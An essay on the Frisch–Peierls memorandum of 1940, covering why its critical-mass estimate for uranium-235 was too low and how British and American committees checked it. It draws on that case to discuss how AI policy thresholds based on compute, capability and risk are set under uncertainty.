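# The Frisch–Peierls Critical-Mass Estimate of 1940 and Acting on Uncertain AI Thresholds

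## Critical mass, AI thresholds and the question that links them

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote the short Frisch–Peierls memorandum in March 1940 to tell the British government that an atomic bomb was possible. Their central estimate was that a bomb would need about one pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). The physicist Cameron Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, gives the result of their calculation as some 600 grams and the modern value for a bare sphere of the metal as about 46 kilograms, so their result was too low by a factor of more than 75.

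The British government took the number seriously. The memorandum led to a committee of physicists and then to a national bomb programme, which later merged with the Manhattan Project, the American effort that produced the bombs of 1945. Frisch and Peierls had also demanded that the government keep the idea secret, in case a rumour gave some German scientist the same thought, and that it start work at once. Could a number so wrong justify either demand? A similar question arises today because governments and AI companies tie legal duties and safety measures to thresholds, set at some quantity of computation or some ability of a model, and these may be as badly placed as the pound of uranium was. Some physics and vocabulary are needed to judge what the 1940 case can and cannot teach the people who set them.

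### Fission, chain reactions and critical mass

An atom's nucleus is a small, dense core of protons and neutrons. In nuclear fission, a nucleus splits into two or more smaller ones. A neutron can cause this by striking the nucleus, and the split releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split other nuclei, which release more neutrons in turn, the process is called a chain reaction. The fission cross-section, expressed in units called barns, measures how likely a neutron is to split a nucleus. The US Department of Energy's *DOE Explains...Nuclear Fission* notes that it depends on the material and on the energy of the incoming particle.

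Uranium has several isotopes, whose atoms all have 92 protons but differ in their number of neutrons. Nearly all natural uranium is uranium-238. Only about 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, and a chain reaction works well only in that isotope, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*. Even a power station needs fuel enriched to about 5 per cent uranium-235, which is about three of the 60 or so tons of uranium in a typical reactor. A bomb of the kind Frisch and Peierls had in mind needed nearly pure uranium-235. As they acknowledged, nobody had yet applied the new methods of separating isotopes to uranium, so whether a bomb was practical depended largely on how much uranium-235 it required.

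Even pure uranium-235 cannot sustain a chain reaction if there is too little of it, because too many neutrons are lost. A neutron from one fission may split another nucleus, be absorbed without splitting one, or escape through the surface. In a small lump, most neutrons escape because the surface is never far away. A larger lump has more material for each unit of surface, so a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus on its way out. At a certain size, fission releases as many neutrons as absorption and escape remove, which is the state the regulator's glossary entry *Criticality* describes. The companion entry *Critical mass* defines the term as the smallest mass that will support a self-sustaining chain reaction.

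Any chain reaction dies out below the critical mass, while above it the fissions multiply. Frisch and Peierls described more than the critical amount as explosive and less as "absolutely safe". The critical mass is a physical fact about uranium, not a limit someone chose, and a physicist with the right inputs can calculate it. Wrong inputs can throw the answer far off. Frisch and Peierls set the fission cross-section much too high, which made their estimate too low, because less uranium is needed when neutrons split nuclei more readily.

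### The two physicists and the road to 1945

Frisch (1904–1979) was from Vienna, earned his doctorate there in 1926 and became known in Hamburg for building experiments. After Hitler came to power in 1933, he moved to London and then spent nearly five years in Copenhagen with the physicist Niels Bohr. At Christmas 1938 he was staying in Sweden with his aunt, the physicist Lise Meitner, when she received puzzling news from Berlin. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Meitner and Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Otto Frisch* credits them with the word "fission". Frisch moved to Birmingham in the summer of 1939.

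Peierls (1907–1995), a Berliner, was the theorist of the pair. He earned his doctorate under Werner Heisenberg in 1929 and worked with Wolfgang Pauli in Zurich and Enrico Fermi in Rome before Birmingham recruited him in 1937. In the autumn of 1939 he published a paper on the theory of critical mass for a pure fissile isotope. Reed explains that Peierls included no numbers because physicists then knew the relevant quantities only roughly.

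Around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen if someone had a large piece of pure uranium-235. According to the University of Birmingham's account, their back-of-envelope calculation showed that a fairly modest amount would have a large effect, contrary to what most physicists believed. They took their memorandum to Marcus Oliphant, the head of the physics department, who sent it to Sir Henry Tizard, chairman of the government's scientific committee on air warfare. Tizard had a new committee look into it. As refugees, Frisch and Peierls could not sit on the committee, but they advised it as consultants.

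Both men later worked at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory of the Manhattan Project. Frisch led the group assigned to determine exactly how much enriched uranium made a critical mass, a figure he had got wrong in 1940. Peierls headed a group of theorists that included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Peierls had recruited Fuchs himself. After the war Peierls argued for nuclear disarmament and, according to Physics Today, chaired Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, from 1970 to 1974.

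Five dates are enough to place the memorandum in time. They come from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* and, for the British committee, the Atomic Archive's *The British Mission*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in uranium |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls write their memorandum |
| July 1941 | The MAUD Committee, the group that examined the memorandum, reports on the use of uranium for a bomb |
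| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District to develop and build the bomb |
| August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

### What a threshold is in AI policy

People choose an AI threshold in advance, unlike a critical mass, which is set by physics. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define a threshold as a predefined point above which additional precautions become necessary. Without one, safety decisions tend to be improvised, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Some safeguards also take a long time to build, so a developer who waits until a dangerous model exists starts late.

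A compute threshold is based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, but it is an indirect indicator of risk. Larger training runs have tended to yield more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but both relationships are loose. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a compute threshold can miss a small model with harmful abilities and overload evaluators with large models that have none. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore recommends using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer testing, and advises against using it alone to decide which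 safeguards a model needs.

A capability threshold is a defined level of what a model can do. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that also state what follows when a model reaches one. The evaluation group METR found twelve developers with such policies when it compiled *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's judgement, Astra could, with suitable tools and access, discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-defended systems, with no human directing each step. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, while a model at "Critical" must also have them during development, whether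 or not OpenAI plans to release it.

A risk threshold defines how much harm is acceptable, usually in terms of both likelihood and severity. Aviation regulators, for example, set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the example that a system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points. Real numbers for X and Y are hard to choose because AI lacks aviation's long records and well-understood ways of failing, and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did.

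AI thresholds are meant to limit harm. Capability is easier to measure than harm, but it is only evidence that harm is possible. Compute is easier still to measure, but it is less direct evidence of harm because it indicates only probable capability. The Frontier Model Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise, and they are the most common kind in developers' frameworks.

There is little agreement on where to set any of these thresholds. Schuett and colleagues invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements in the autumn of 2024, and 166 took part. Most agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They divided over what role compute thresholds should play, and they reached no consensus on how to justify a specific threshold of any type. Some doubted that thresholds suit AI at all, and the survey probably understates this doubt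 because it had no direct question on the point. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody had yet published an authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds for severe risk, although the AI Seoul Summit of 2024 had made that a goal. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of technical change.

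### When an error matters

Frisch and Peierls's figure of a pound of uranium was a threshold estimate, meaning the best available figure for the point at which a danger begins. An AI threshold is also a threshold estimate, at least when it is meant to mark the start of danger and not merely to select models for inspection. A threshold estimate, such as an ordinary weight limit, can be badly wrong and still lead to the right decision.

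Suppose an engineer estimates that an old bridge will give way under 10 tonnes, when it would actually bear 25. A haulier wants to send a 40-tonne lorry across, and the engineer tells him to take another road. The estimate is too low by a factor of two and a half, but the advice is right because the lorry would still have brought the bridge down. The advice would be wrong only if the bridge could carry 40 tonnes. That figure is the decision boundary, the value of the threshold at which the right decision would change. The engineer's estimate is directionally sound, meaning that it is wrong in size but falls on the same side of the decision boundary as the true value.

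If the lorry weighs 15 tonnes, the boundary moves to 15, and a haulier relying on the same estimate would make a pointless detour. If the engineer had come much closer and said 30 tonnes, a 28-tonne lorry would fall into the river while crossing, even though the estimate was off by only a fifth. The size of an error is little guide to its consequences unless we know which decision depends on the estimate.

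The factor of more than 75 does not by itself answer the question about 1940. The answer depends on how large the critical mass would have had to be before an atomic bomb stopped being worth building, or fearing, in that war, and whether 46 kilograms fell short of that. There was also more than one decision to make. Keeping a few typed pages secret took little effort at first and could make sense even if the critical mass was probably very large. A plant for separating isotopes was worth its price only if it could produce enough uranium-235 in time. Frisch and Peierls conceded that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to construct, and they urged the government to at least separate a small sample, which would settle the point. AI policy measures also differ in how much they demand, since requiring a developer to report a large training run is a far lighter step than requiring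 the developer to stop it.

### Two senses of "justified"

Calling a decision justified can mean that it was reasonable given what people knew at the time, or that it proved right. A decision can easily be justified in one sense but not the other. A haulier who ignores a careful bridge inspection and crosses safely has been lucky, but his decision was still unreasonable.

The estimate was fairly reasonable given the evidence available in 1940. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) calls the result a gross underestimate but argues that the cross-section behind it, 10 barns, was "not unreasonable at the time". Frisch and Peierls also told their readers that the critical size was the one uncertain part of their case. Their demand for urgency also depended on a belief about Germany, for which they had much less evidence. They thought it quite conceivable that German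 scientists were developing the weapon, but admitted that they had no information that anyone else had even had the idea.

A bomb made from uranium-235 did work, so Frisch and Peierls were right in their main claim. But they had wanted one quickly as a counter-threat to a German bomb, and Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945, ten weeks before the first atomic test. A reader can accept their estimate and still doubt the need for hurry. Most AI thresholds cannot yet be checked against later events, so anyone who sets one in 2026 has to defend it on present evidence.

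## What the 1940 memorandum said and why its number was wrong

In 1939, physicists who considered a uranium bomb thought it would need tonnes of uranium. That May, the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate of the critical mass, about 40 tonnes of uranium oxide. He thought that a shell of iron or lead, which would reflect some of the escaping neutrons, might reduce this to about 12 tonnes, still too heavy for any bomber of the day.

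Peierls took up the problem because he was puzzled by Perrin's result that a lump of uranium slightly below the critical size would behave quite differently from one slightly above it. He suspected that Perrin's rough mathematics had produced this sudden change, but he worked out a better version of the theory and found the same thing. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1979 that he had been unsure whether to publish because the topic was dangerous. Frisch concluded from a new paper on the theory of fission by Niels Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler that a chain reaction with fast neutrons was not practical, so Peierls saw no reason to hold his own paper back. Peierls later recalled that the critical mass had seemed to be "of the order of tons" and that the paper had therefore seemed irrelevant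 to weapons.

Perrin's and Peierls's earlier estimates were both for natural uranium. Perrin's figure of 40 tonnes was based in part on far too many neutrons per fission. Frisch and Peierls explained in their memorandum that even a large block of ordinary uranium would not sustain a chain reaction, because uranium-238 absorbs too many of the neutrons. Their 1940 estimate of a pound addressed a new question about a different material, so it would be misleading to treat it as a correction of the earlier estimates.

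Frisch asked that question partly because he was free to work on nuclear physics. Britain had classed both men as enemy aliens and kept them away from radar, the secret work at Birmingham, but let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive. When Frisch raised the idea of a lump of pure uranium-235, it struck Peierls as "a sort of science fiction situation". Laboratories had separated isotopes only in micrograms or milligrams, and only for elements easier to handle than uranium. Peierls later remarked that any competent nuclear physicist would have reached similar answers, and that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking.

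### From tons to a pound

The formula in Peierls's paper needed a few numbers for uranium-235, and Frisch and Peierls had to guess the most important one. Their guesses gave a critical mass of 600 grams, the figure they used in the memorandum's technical part, written for physicists. In the shorter non-technical part, which a minister might read, they wrote "about one pound". A pound is roughly 450 grams, so this rounding cut the estimate by a quarter, though it was already far too low. The modern value of about 46 kilograms is some 77 times the 600-gram figure and about 100 times the one-pound figure.

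The error came mainly from the fission cross-section. Frisch and Peierls used 10 barns for fast neutrons, while the best modern value is 1.2 barns, according to the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021) in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Their value made uranium-235 look about eight times easier to split than it is.

A March 1994 footnote in a reprint of the memorandum calls the 10 barns "a surprising slip". The footnote is unsigned, but Peierls almost certainly wrote it, since Frisch had died in 1979. Peierls thought the correct cross-section was about a third of the 1940 figure, which would make the true critical radius about three times larger. A sphere three times as wide holds 27 times as much, so he concluded that the 1940 critical mass was about 30 times too small. Even this correction was too small. The modern cross-section is about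 an eighth of 10 barns, and the estimate was 77 times too small. By the same reasoning, an eightfold error in the cross-section would have made the estimate more than 500 times too small, but two other mistakes raised the result and partly offset the error. Frisch and Peierls set the density of uranium too low, and they left out the neutrons that bounce off nuclei and so stay in the metal longer.

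In 1979 Peierls had judged the estimate even more generously, telling Sherwin that the answer had been "a matter of a few pounds" and was not very far out. He argued that two mistakes had pushed the estimate in opposite directions. He and Frisch had overrated the cross-section, but they had also left out the surrounding layer of ordinary uranium that would reflect neutrons back into the uranium-235 and so reduce the amount needed. He had a point, since 46 kilograms is the figure for a bare sphere and therefore a somewhat harsh comparison. But a reflector would have to reduce the critical mass a great deal to make up for a 77-fold error.

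### The dispute over 10 barns

Mark Chadwick thinks the figure probably came from Paris, where a group at the Radium Institute had published a cross-section of 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons in 1939. But the Paris group had measured collisions of every kind in natural uranium, while Frisch and Peierls needed the cross-section for fission alone in the rare isotope, uranium-235.

Their technical part probably explains why they used one number for the other. They wrote that nobody had measured how uranium-235 behaves when fast neutrons strike it, but that "rather simple theoretical arguments" showed that almost every collision would cause fission. If so, the cross-section for all collisions and the cross-section for fission would be nearly the same, and the Paris figure would do for both. This would also fit what Peierls told Sherwin, that he and Frisch had taken the theory of Bohr and Wheeler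 "too literally". But most fast neutrons that hit a uranium-235 nucleus do not split it.

Historians and physicists still disagree about how bad a mistake this was. J. M. Pearson defends the choice as reasonable for its time in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), an article in the European Physical Journal H, instead calls two of the memorandum's assumptions "physically wrong". One was a fission cross-section that the article says was twenty times the value known in 1940. The other was that neutrons would not scatter, meaning bounce off nuclei without splitting them, although physicists already knew that uranium scatters neutrons strongly.

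Pearson's defence depends on what "known" means. Nobody had measured fission in a pure sample of uranium-235 with fast neutrons, but Merle Tuve of the Carnegie Institution in Washington had come close. He had bombarded natural uranium with neutrons too slow to split much uranium-238, so most of the fissions he saw had to come from the small share of uranium-235. His result implied a fission cross-section of about 0.4 barns. Bohr and Wheeler had printed it in the paper that Frisch and Peierls relied on for their theory, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that the two men seem not to have noticed. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, did know of it and realised that their critical mass must be too small. Bohr had also expected that no fission cross-section for fast neutrons would exceed the area that the nucleus presents as a target, which is about 1.7 barns, and the ten barns that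 Frisch and Peierls used was nearly six times that.

The critics have the better case on the narrow question of the cross-section. Frisch and Peierls made an honest and understandable choice, but a more careful reading of a paper they already had would have given them reason to avoid it.

Tuve's value, the best measurement in print, was itself about three times too low. Had Frisch and Peierls used it, they would have greatly overestimated the critical mass instead of underestimating it, perhaps by so much that they would have dropped the idea. In March 1940, that might have been the more serious error.

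Reed takes a third view, that the estimate was far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound. Most of the technical part holds even if the cross-section changes. Frisch and Peierls saw that a bomb needed separated uranium-235 and a reaction driven by fast neutrons. They explained that a reaction driven by slow neutrons would blow the material apart too early and release little more energy than an ordinary explosive. They also stated both assumptions that the 2026 article criticizes, the 10-barn cross-section and the absence of scattering, so any physicist who read the technical part could see what to check. Reed (2022), in *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, warns that later reprints repeat copying errors and recommends the version in Peierls's collected papers.

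The analysis was sound, but it was of limited use to a government deciding whether to build a plant. That decision depended heavily on the amount of uranium needed, which Frisch and Peierls got wrong.

### Did Frisch inflate the number on purpose?

Frisch may have known that the cross-section was too high. In the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with Otto Robert Frisch*, conducted by Charles Weiner on 3 May 1967, he reportedly said that he had put "a vastly optimistic figure" for the cross-section into Peierls's formula. This could be an admission that he deliberately chose a high number, perhaps to see the best case.

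If Frisch deliberately exaggerated the cross-section, the memorandum was less candid than it looks, because he and Peierls told the government that they were "fairly confident" of a pound or so. His remark deserves some weight, since Peierls had left the arithmetic to him and he was in the best position to know why he had picked 10 barns. But Frisch was speaking 27 years later, when every physicist knew that the figure was far too high, and he may have called it "optimistic" only in hindsight. Peierls remembered an honest guess and their amazement at the result, which is not how someone who had watched a colleague inflate the figure would describe it. A mistake seems likelier than deliberate exaggeration, but the recollections are too late and too imprecise to rule out exaggeration.

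### The other claims in hindsight

The non-technical part makes a series of claims besides the pound, and they have aged very differently.

| Claim in the memorandum | In hindsight |
|---|---|
| The bomb would equal 1,000 tons of dynamite | Too low |
| The blast would probably destroy the centre of a big city | Right |
| There would be no effective defence | Right in practice |
| Use would probably kill large numbers of civilians | Right |
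| The cost would not be prohibitive | Far too hopeful |
| Separation could take several months at best | Wrong |
| The plant could escape attention | Wrong |
| Germany might be developing the bomb | A fair suspicion, but overdrawn |
| Secrecy was extremely important | A judgement that hardly depends on the pound |

Frisch and Peierls predicted the weapon's effects well. Reed calls their estimate of 1,000 tons "very conservative" and notes that their prediction about city centres came true at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They were a little too sweeping about defence. They told the lay reader that no effective shelters were available for use on a large scale, but acknowledged in the technical part that deep cellars or tunnels might be fairly safe from the radiation. The distinction would have made little difference to the population of a large city. Reed sees their idea of a counter-threat as anticipating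 the mutual deterrence of the Cold War.

Frisch and Peierls foresaw the civilian deaths and added that these might make the bomb "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". This was more a moral reservation than a forecast, and both men still went on to work on the bomb.

Their claims about the effort required were much worse. They admitted that they lacked the experience of large chemical plants to estimate the cost reliably, but in the same sentence called it "certainly not prohibitive". In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's interview, Peierls recalled thinking that the bomb would be worth having even if the separation plant cost as much as a battleship, which he called a great understatement. Sherwin put the eventual American bill at more than two billion dollars, and Peierls agreed that it would have bought many battleships. Bohr was closer in 1939, when he remarked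 that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country. The United States could afford the cost, but that does not vindicate the two physicists' claim, because they were advising Britain and had something like one battleship in mind.

The estimate of "several months" was also wrong. Frisch and Peierls meant the time needed to separate enough uranium in the most favourable circumstances, and they sketched a plant of about 100,000 separating tubes that would yield 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would have taken six days, but 46 kilograms would have taken about fifteen months. Their low estimate of the critical mass made the schedule look short. Mark Chadwick writes that substantial amounts of enriched uranium reached Los Alamos only from late 1944, more than four years after the memorandum and more than two after the US Army took over the work. Frisch and Peierls also chose the wrong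 process. They thought that only the German chemist Klaus Clusius's method could separate the amounts required, but *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman 2020) credits Franz Simon, who devised a different method, with a major contribution to the bomb.

The longer schedule both strengthens and weakens the argument for urgency. A country that needs years to make a bomb has to start earlier, which supports the demand to begin at once. But Germany would also have needed years, so it was less likely to have a bomb before the war ended.

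Frisch and Peierls wrote that a separation plant "need not be of such a size as to attract attention", so they advised the government to look for indirect signs of a German project. They suggested watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Clusius, who they thought would probably run the plant. Their wrong number made the German threat look harder to rule out than it was. If a pound had been enough, Britain could have found no sign of a German plant and still had little reason to relax. A plant that has to supply tens of kilograms is far harder to hide, so the failure to find one would have been much better evidence that none existed.

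Frisch and Peierls were right that German physicists might be working on uranium, though perhaps not on a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) reports that when Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, heard about Hiroshima, he could not believe that the Americans had obtained the two tons of uranium-235 he thought a bomb required. It also reports that the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Heisenberg could not have been working on a weapon.

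The error does the least damage to the memorandum's case for secrecy. Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that all the theoretical data were already in print, but they wanted to keep Germany from learning the connection between separating uranium and making a bomb. That connection would have been just as revealing if the memorandum had given the critical mass as 46 kilograms. In 1979 Peierls still thought that the question had been the important thing, and he doubted whether the Germans had ever asked it in the same form. If anything, the wrong figure was a reason for more secrecy, because a bomb that needs a pound of uranium is more tempting than one that needs a hundredweight. To keep the memorandum secret, Peierls typed it himself and made a single carbon copy.

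### How sure the authors were

Frisch and Peierls correctly named the critical size as the weak point of their case. They said their estimate relied on "certain theoretical ideas" that nobody had yet confirmed. They gave no range, but wrote that the technical difficulties would increase if the critical size turned out to be "appreciably larger". A minister could not have told from this whether to allow for two pounds or a hundred, and the sort of plant Britain needed depended on the answer.

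Frisch and Peierls also told the lay reader that the critical size was the *only* uncertainty, but their own technical part contradicts this. There they called any estimate of what the radiation would do to people "rather uncertain", because nobody knew how materials would behave in so large an explosion. They also did not know what dose a person could safely receive, and they had no reliable estimate of the cost. The summary therefore overstated how much they knew about matters that officials would have to plan for.

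Frisch and Peierls's plan for testing their estimate was better than the estimate itself. The government would have a small sample of uranium-235 separated to settle the critical size. Meanwhile, physicists could do other experiments, which would not be conclusive but could strongly support the estimate if they came out well. This is a form of staged commitment, in which a government spends a little first and more only if a check supports it. A reader who thought the one-pound estimate was probably wrong could still have agreed to the plan, because the first stage would cost little and would show how far off the estimate was.

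A page earlier, Frisch and Peierls had also called for production to start "as soon and as rapidly as possible", arguing that it would be too late to begin once Germany was known to have the bomb. They did not say which request should come first, or whether production should wait for the sample. Starting production meant building a plant of unknown cost based on an unconfirmed figure, and a 77-fold error could easily have made that a bad investment. Requesting the sample was justified if there was just a fair chance that the critical mass was small enough to matter.

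Frisch and Peierls overestimated how definitely a small sample would settle the point. In 1942 the American physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, wrote to Peierls estimating the cross-section at 2 barns, give or take 0.5. This was far better than 10, but the modern value of 1.2 is still below his range. According to Mark Chadwick, the uncertainties in the nuclear data at the start of the American project often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent, and physicists needed until 1945 to bring many of them below 5 to 10 per cent.

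## How Britain and the United States checked the estimate, 1940 to 1941

In the spring of 1939, a year before the memorandum, Tizard put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. The physicists George Paget Thomson and Lawrence Bragg had urged the government to secure uranium ore from the Belgian Congo before Germany could, and officials asked Tizard whether the concern was justified. The government did not buy the ore at once. Like most scientists, Tizard was sceptical, but he let some research go ahead. Thomson at Imperial College London and Oliphant at Birmingham each took on experiments with uranium.

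A chance of 1 in 100,000 can justify a few university experiments when a war is at stake, but hardly a factory. By February 1940 Thomson's team had failed to produce a chain reaction in natural uranium, and he had decided the subject was not worth pursuing. His result did not apply to pure uranium-235, which nobody had enough of to test.

### A committee to settle the question

Oliphant sent Tizard the memorandum with a covering letter, saying he was convinced that the government should take the matter "rather seriously", if only to make sure that the other side was not making such a bomb. Tizard passed the papers to Thomson, who had just given up on uranium. Jacques Allier, a French intelligence officer who had helped to remove Norway's stock of heavy water, told Thomson and his colleagues that the Germans had shown an interest in it too. Heavy water is a rare form of water useful in some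 nuclear reactors.

Thomson chaired the new committee, which first met on 10 April 1940. It took the name MAUD from a telegram containing a message from Bohr to "Maud Ray Kent". Maud Ray was Bohr's housekeeper and came from Kent, but British physicists suspected the words were a code, perhaps an anagram about radium.

To find out whether a uranium bomb was feasible, the committee needed a better figure for the critical size, a practical way to separate uranium-235 and an estimate of the damage a bomb would do. Four universities shared the work and at first paid for it themselves. Government money arrived only in September 1940, in contracts that eventually came to about £12,000, along with a £5,000 order for a uranium compound. The committee later estimated that a separation plant would cost £5 million, about 300 times that combined amount. The government had therefore acted on the cheaper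 of Frisch and Peierls's two requests, to test the estimate, and left production for later.

### Chadwick's correction

James Chadwick, who ran the Liverpool part of the work, had seen that the memorandum's figure of 10 barns was far above the roughly 0.4 barns implied by Tuve's published measurement. He suspected, as Mark Chadwick recounts, that Tuve's value was too low, because it was so much smaller than the area the nucleus presents as a target. He was right to distrust both figures, since the modern value of 1.2 barns lies between them. He and Frisch began new measurements on Liverpool's cyclotron, a particle accelerator that had started working just before the war.

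Liverpool had no pure uranium-235, so physicists there used natural uranium, and their inconclusive results tended to support Frisch and Peierls. Better evidence came from the United States, where by March 1941 the physicist Alfred Nier had separated a microscopic sample of uranium-235 and Tuve's team in Washington was measuring its cross-section. The sample was too valuable to send to Britain, so James Chadwick sent the Americans a list of the measurements he wanted. They found a smaller cross-section than Frisch and Peierls had assumed, which raised the estimated critical mass from 600 grams to about 8 kilograms. This was still less than a fifth of the modern figure for a bare sphere, but most of the original error had gone.

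In *Interview of James Chadwick* (Weiner, 1969), Chadwick recalled that all the experimental work showing a bomb to be feasible had come from the Liverpool cyclotron. This is hard to reconcile with the inconclusive results and the role of the American sample. He may have meant that the Liverpool work had persuaded him personally, or he may have remembered events as simpler than they were.

The British check was also less independent than it looks. Frisch worked on the measurements at Liverpool, while Peierls led the Birmingham group and interpreted experimental data from the other laboratories. From September 1940 both men sat on the committee's technical sub-committee. They were therefore helping to judge their own estimate. This makes the American measurement more important, because it came from the man whose earlier result had contradicted them.

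### 25 pounds and £5 million

Thomson drafted the committee's report in June 1941, and James Chadwick did much of the editing. The final version, the MAUD Committee's *Use of Uranium for a Bomb* (1941), dates from July, though some later copies give the date as March 1941. The members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief" and had become steadily more convinced.

The MAUD Committee (1941) concluded that a bomb containing about 25 lb (11 kg) of uranium-235 would be as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant producing about a kilogram a day, enough for three bombs a month, would cost about £5 million. Imperial Chemical Industries, the British chemical company, thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 if no major unforeseen difficulty arose. The committee expected the work to still have value if the war ended, because no nation would want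 to be without such a weapon unless all of them disarmed.

The committee admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because making even the smallest possible bomb would take a great deal of time and money. The small sample that Frisch and Peierls had asked for could improve the calculation, but it could not demonstrate an explosion. Some uncertainty about the critical size therefore remained. The committee thought it most unlikely that its best estimate was wrong enough to "invalidate the general conclusions".

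That claim proved correct. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, report that Oak Ridge, the American enrichment site in Tennessee, had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium by mid-August 1945, enough for one bomb. A uranium bomb was practicable even though the committee's estimate of 25 lb was about a sixth of that amount. But the committee's readers in 1941 could not easily check the claim, because it gave no range for the critical size and did not say how large an error would have changed its conclusion.

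The committee wanted work to continue "on the highest priority", and it asked the government to begin planning a factory and training the people who would supervise it. But it saw no need for "really large expenditure" until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. Planning and training were slow and fairly cheap, so it made sense to start them early and build the factory only after the test. This staged commitment settled the order of testing and production, which the memorandum had left open.

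Winston Churchill, the prime minister, took up the proposal on the advice of his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. On 30 August 1941 he wrote to the chiefs of staff that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. According to H.M. Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945), the chiefs recommended immediate action with the maximum priority. The government then set up a directorate, under the deliberately dull name Tube Alloys, to run the research. The government had not yet decided whether to build full-scale plants.

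### How the report changed American policy

The United States had set up an official uranium committee in October 1939, but in the summer of 1941 the country was not close to starting a bomb programme. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, had asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and the physicist Arthur Compton chaired its review.

In its first report, of 17 May 1941, the National Academy of Sciences committee recommended six months of intensified work, followed by another review. It expected the results to support a large programme but acknowledged that they might show that vigorous effort was no longer justified. Most of the report concerned chain reactions in ordinary uranium. The committee discussed radioactive materials that aircraft could scatter over enemy territory, then power for submarines, and then bombs, which it thought could hardly be ready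 before 1945.

A second Academy report followed on 11 July and disappointed Bush. A few days later he and his deputy in organising war research, Harvard president James Conant, received a draft of the MAUD report from London. It contained specific plans for a bomb from scientists whom they and President Roosevelt respected, as *The Manhattan Project* explains. Oliphant flew over in late August, officially to talk about radar, and pressed the case in person.

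The MAUD report seems to have helped change Conant's mind about the uranium project. In a remark from September 1941 that appears in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), he said he had argued for putting the project "in wraps for the duration of the war". He added that he now had before him plans for a definite weapon, and that if anyone was going to make it, the United States had to be first. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls the report the proof that Bush and Conant had been waiting for, but that seems truer of Bush.

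Bush asked Compton for a third review, this time of the critical mass and the destructive power, partly to verify the British results. Without waiting for the answer, he described the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and stressed how uncertain they were. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* recounts that Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development. Production would need a further decision from the president.

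Compton's third report, of 6 November, put the mass of uranium-235 needed at between 2 and 100 kilograms (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). According to the report, the range was so wide mainly because physicists could not measure the relevant cross-section well without more separated uranium. Two readings of the existing data gave fission cross-sections of about 0.5 and 3 barns, and the committee thought the higher one more likely. The modern value falls between them. The report's fiftyfold range included the correct mass, whereas the memorandum's 600 grams and the British 25 lb were both wrong.

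The Academy committee added that the question of the bomb's size within these limits was "not one of major importance", because a larger bomb would also do more damage. If destroying a city takes a given amount of uranium, it matters less whether that uranium is in one bomb or several. The critical mass still determines how long a country waits for its first bomb. But a plant producing a kilogram a day, as the British had proposed, would take two days to make 2 kilograms and a little over three months to make 100, a small difference compared with the years needed to build the plant.

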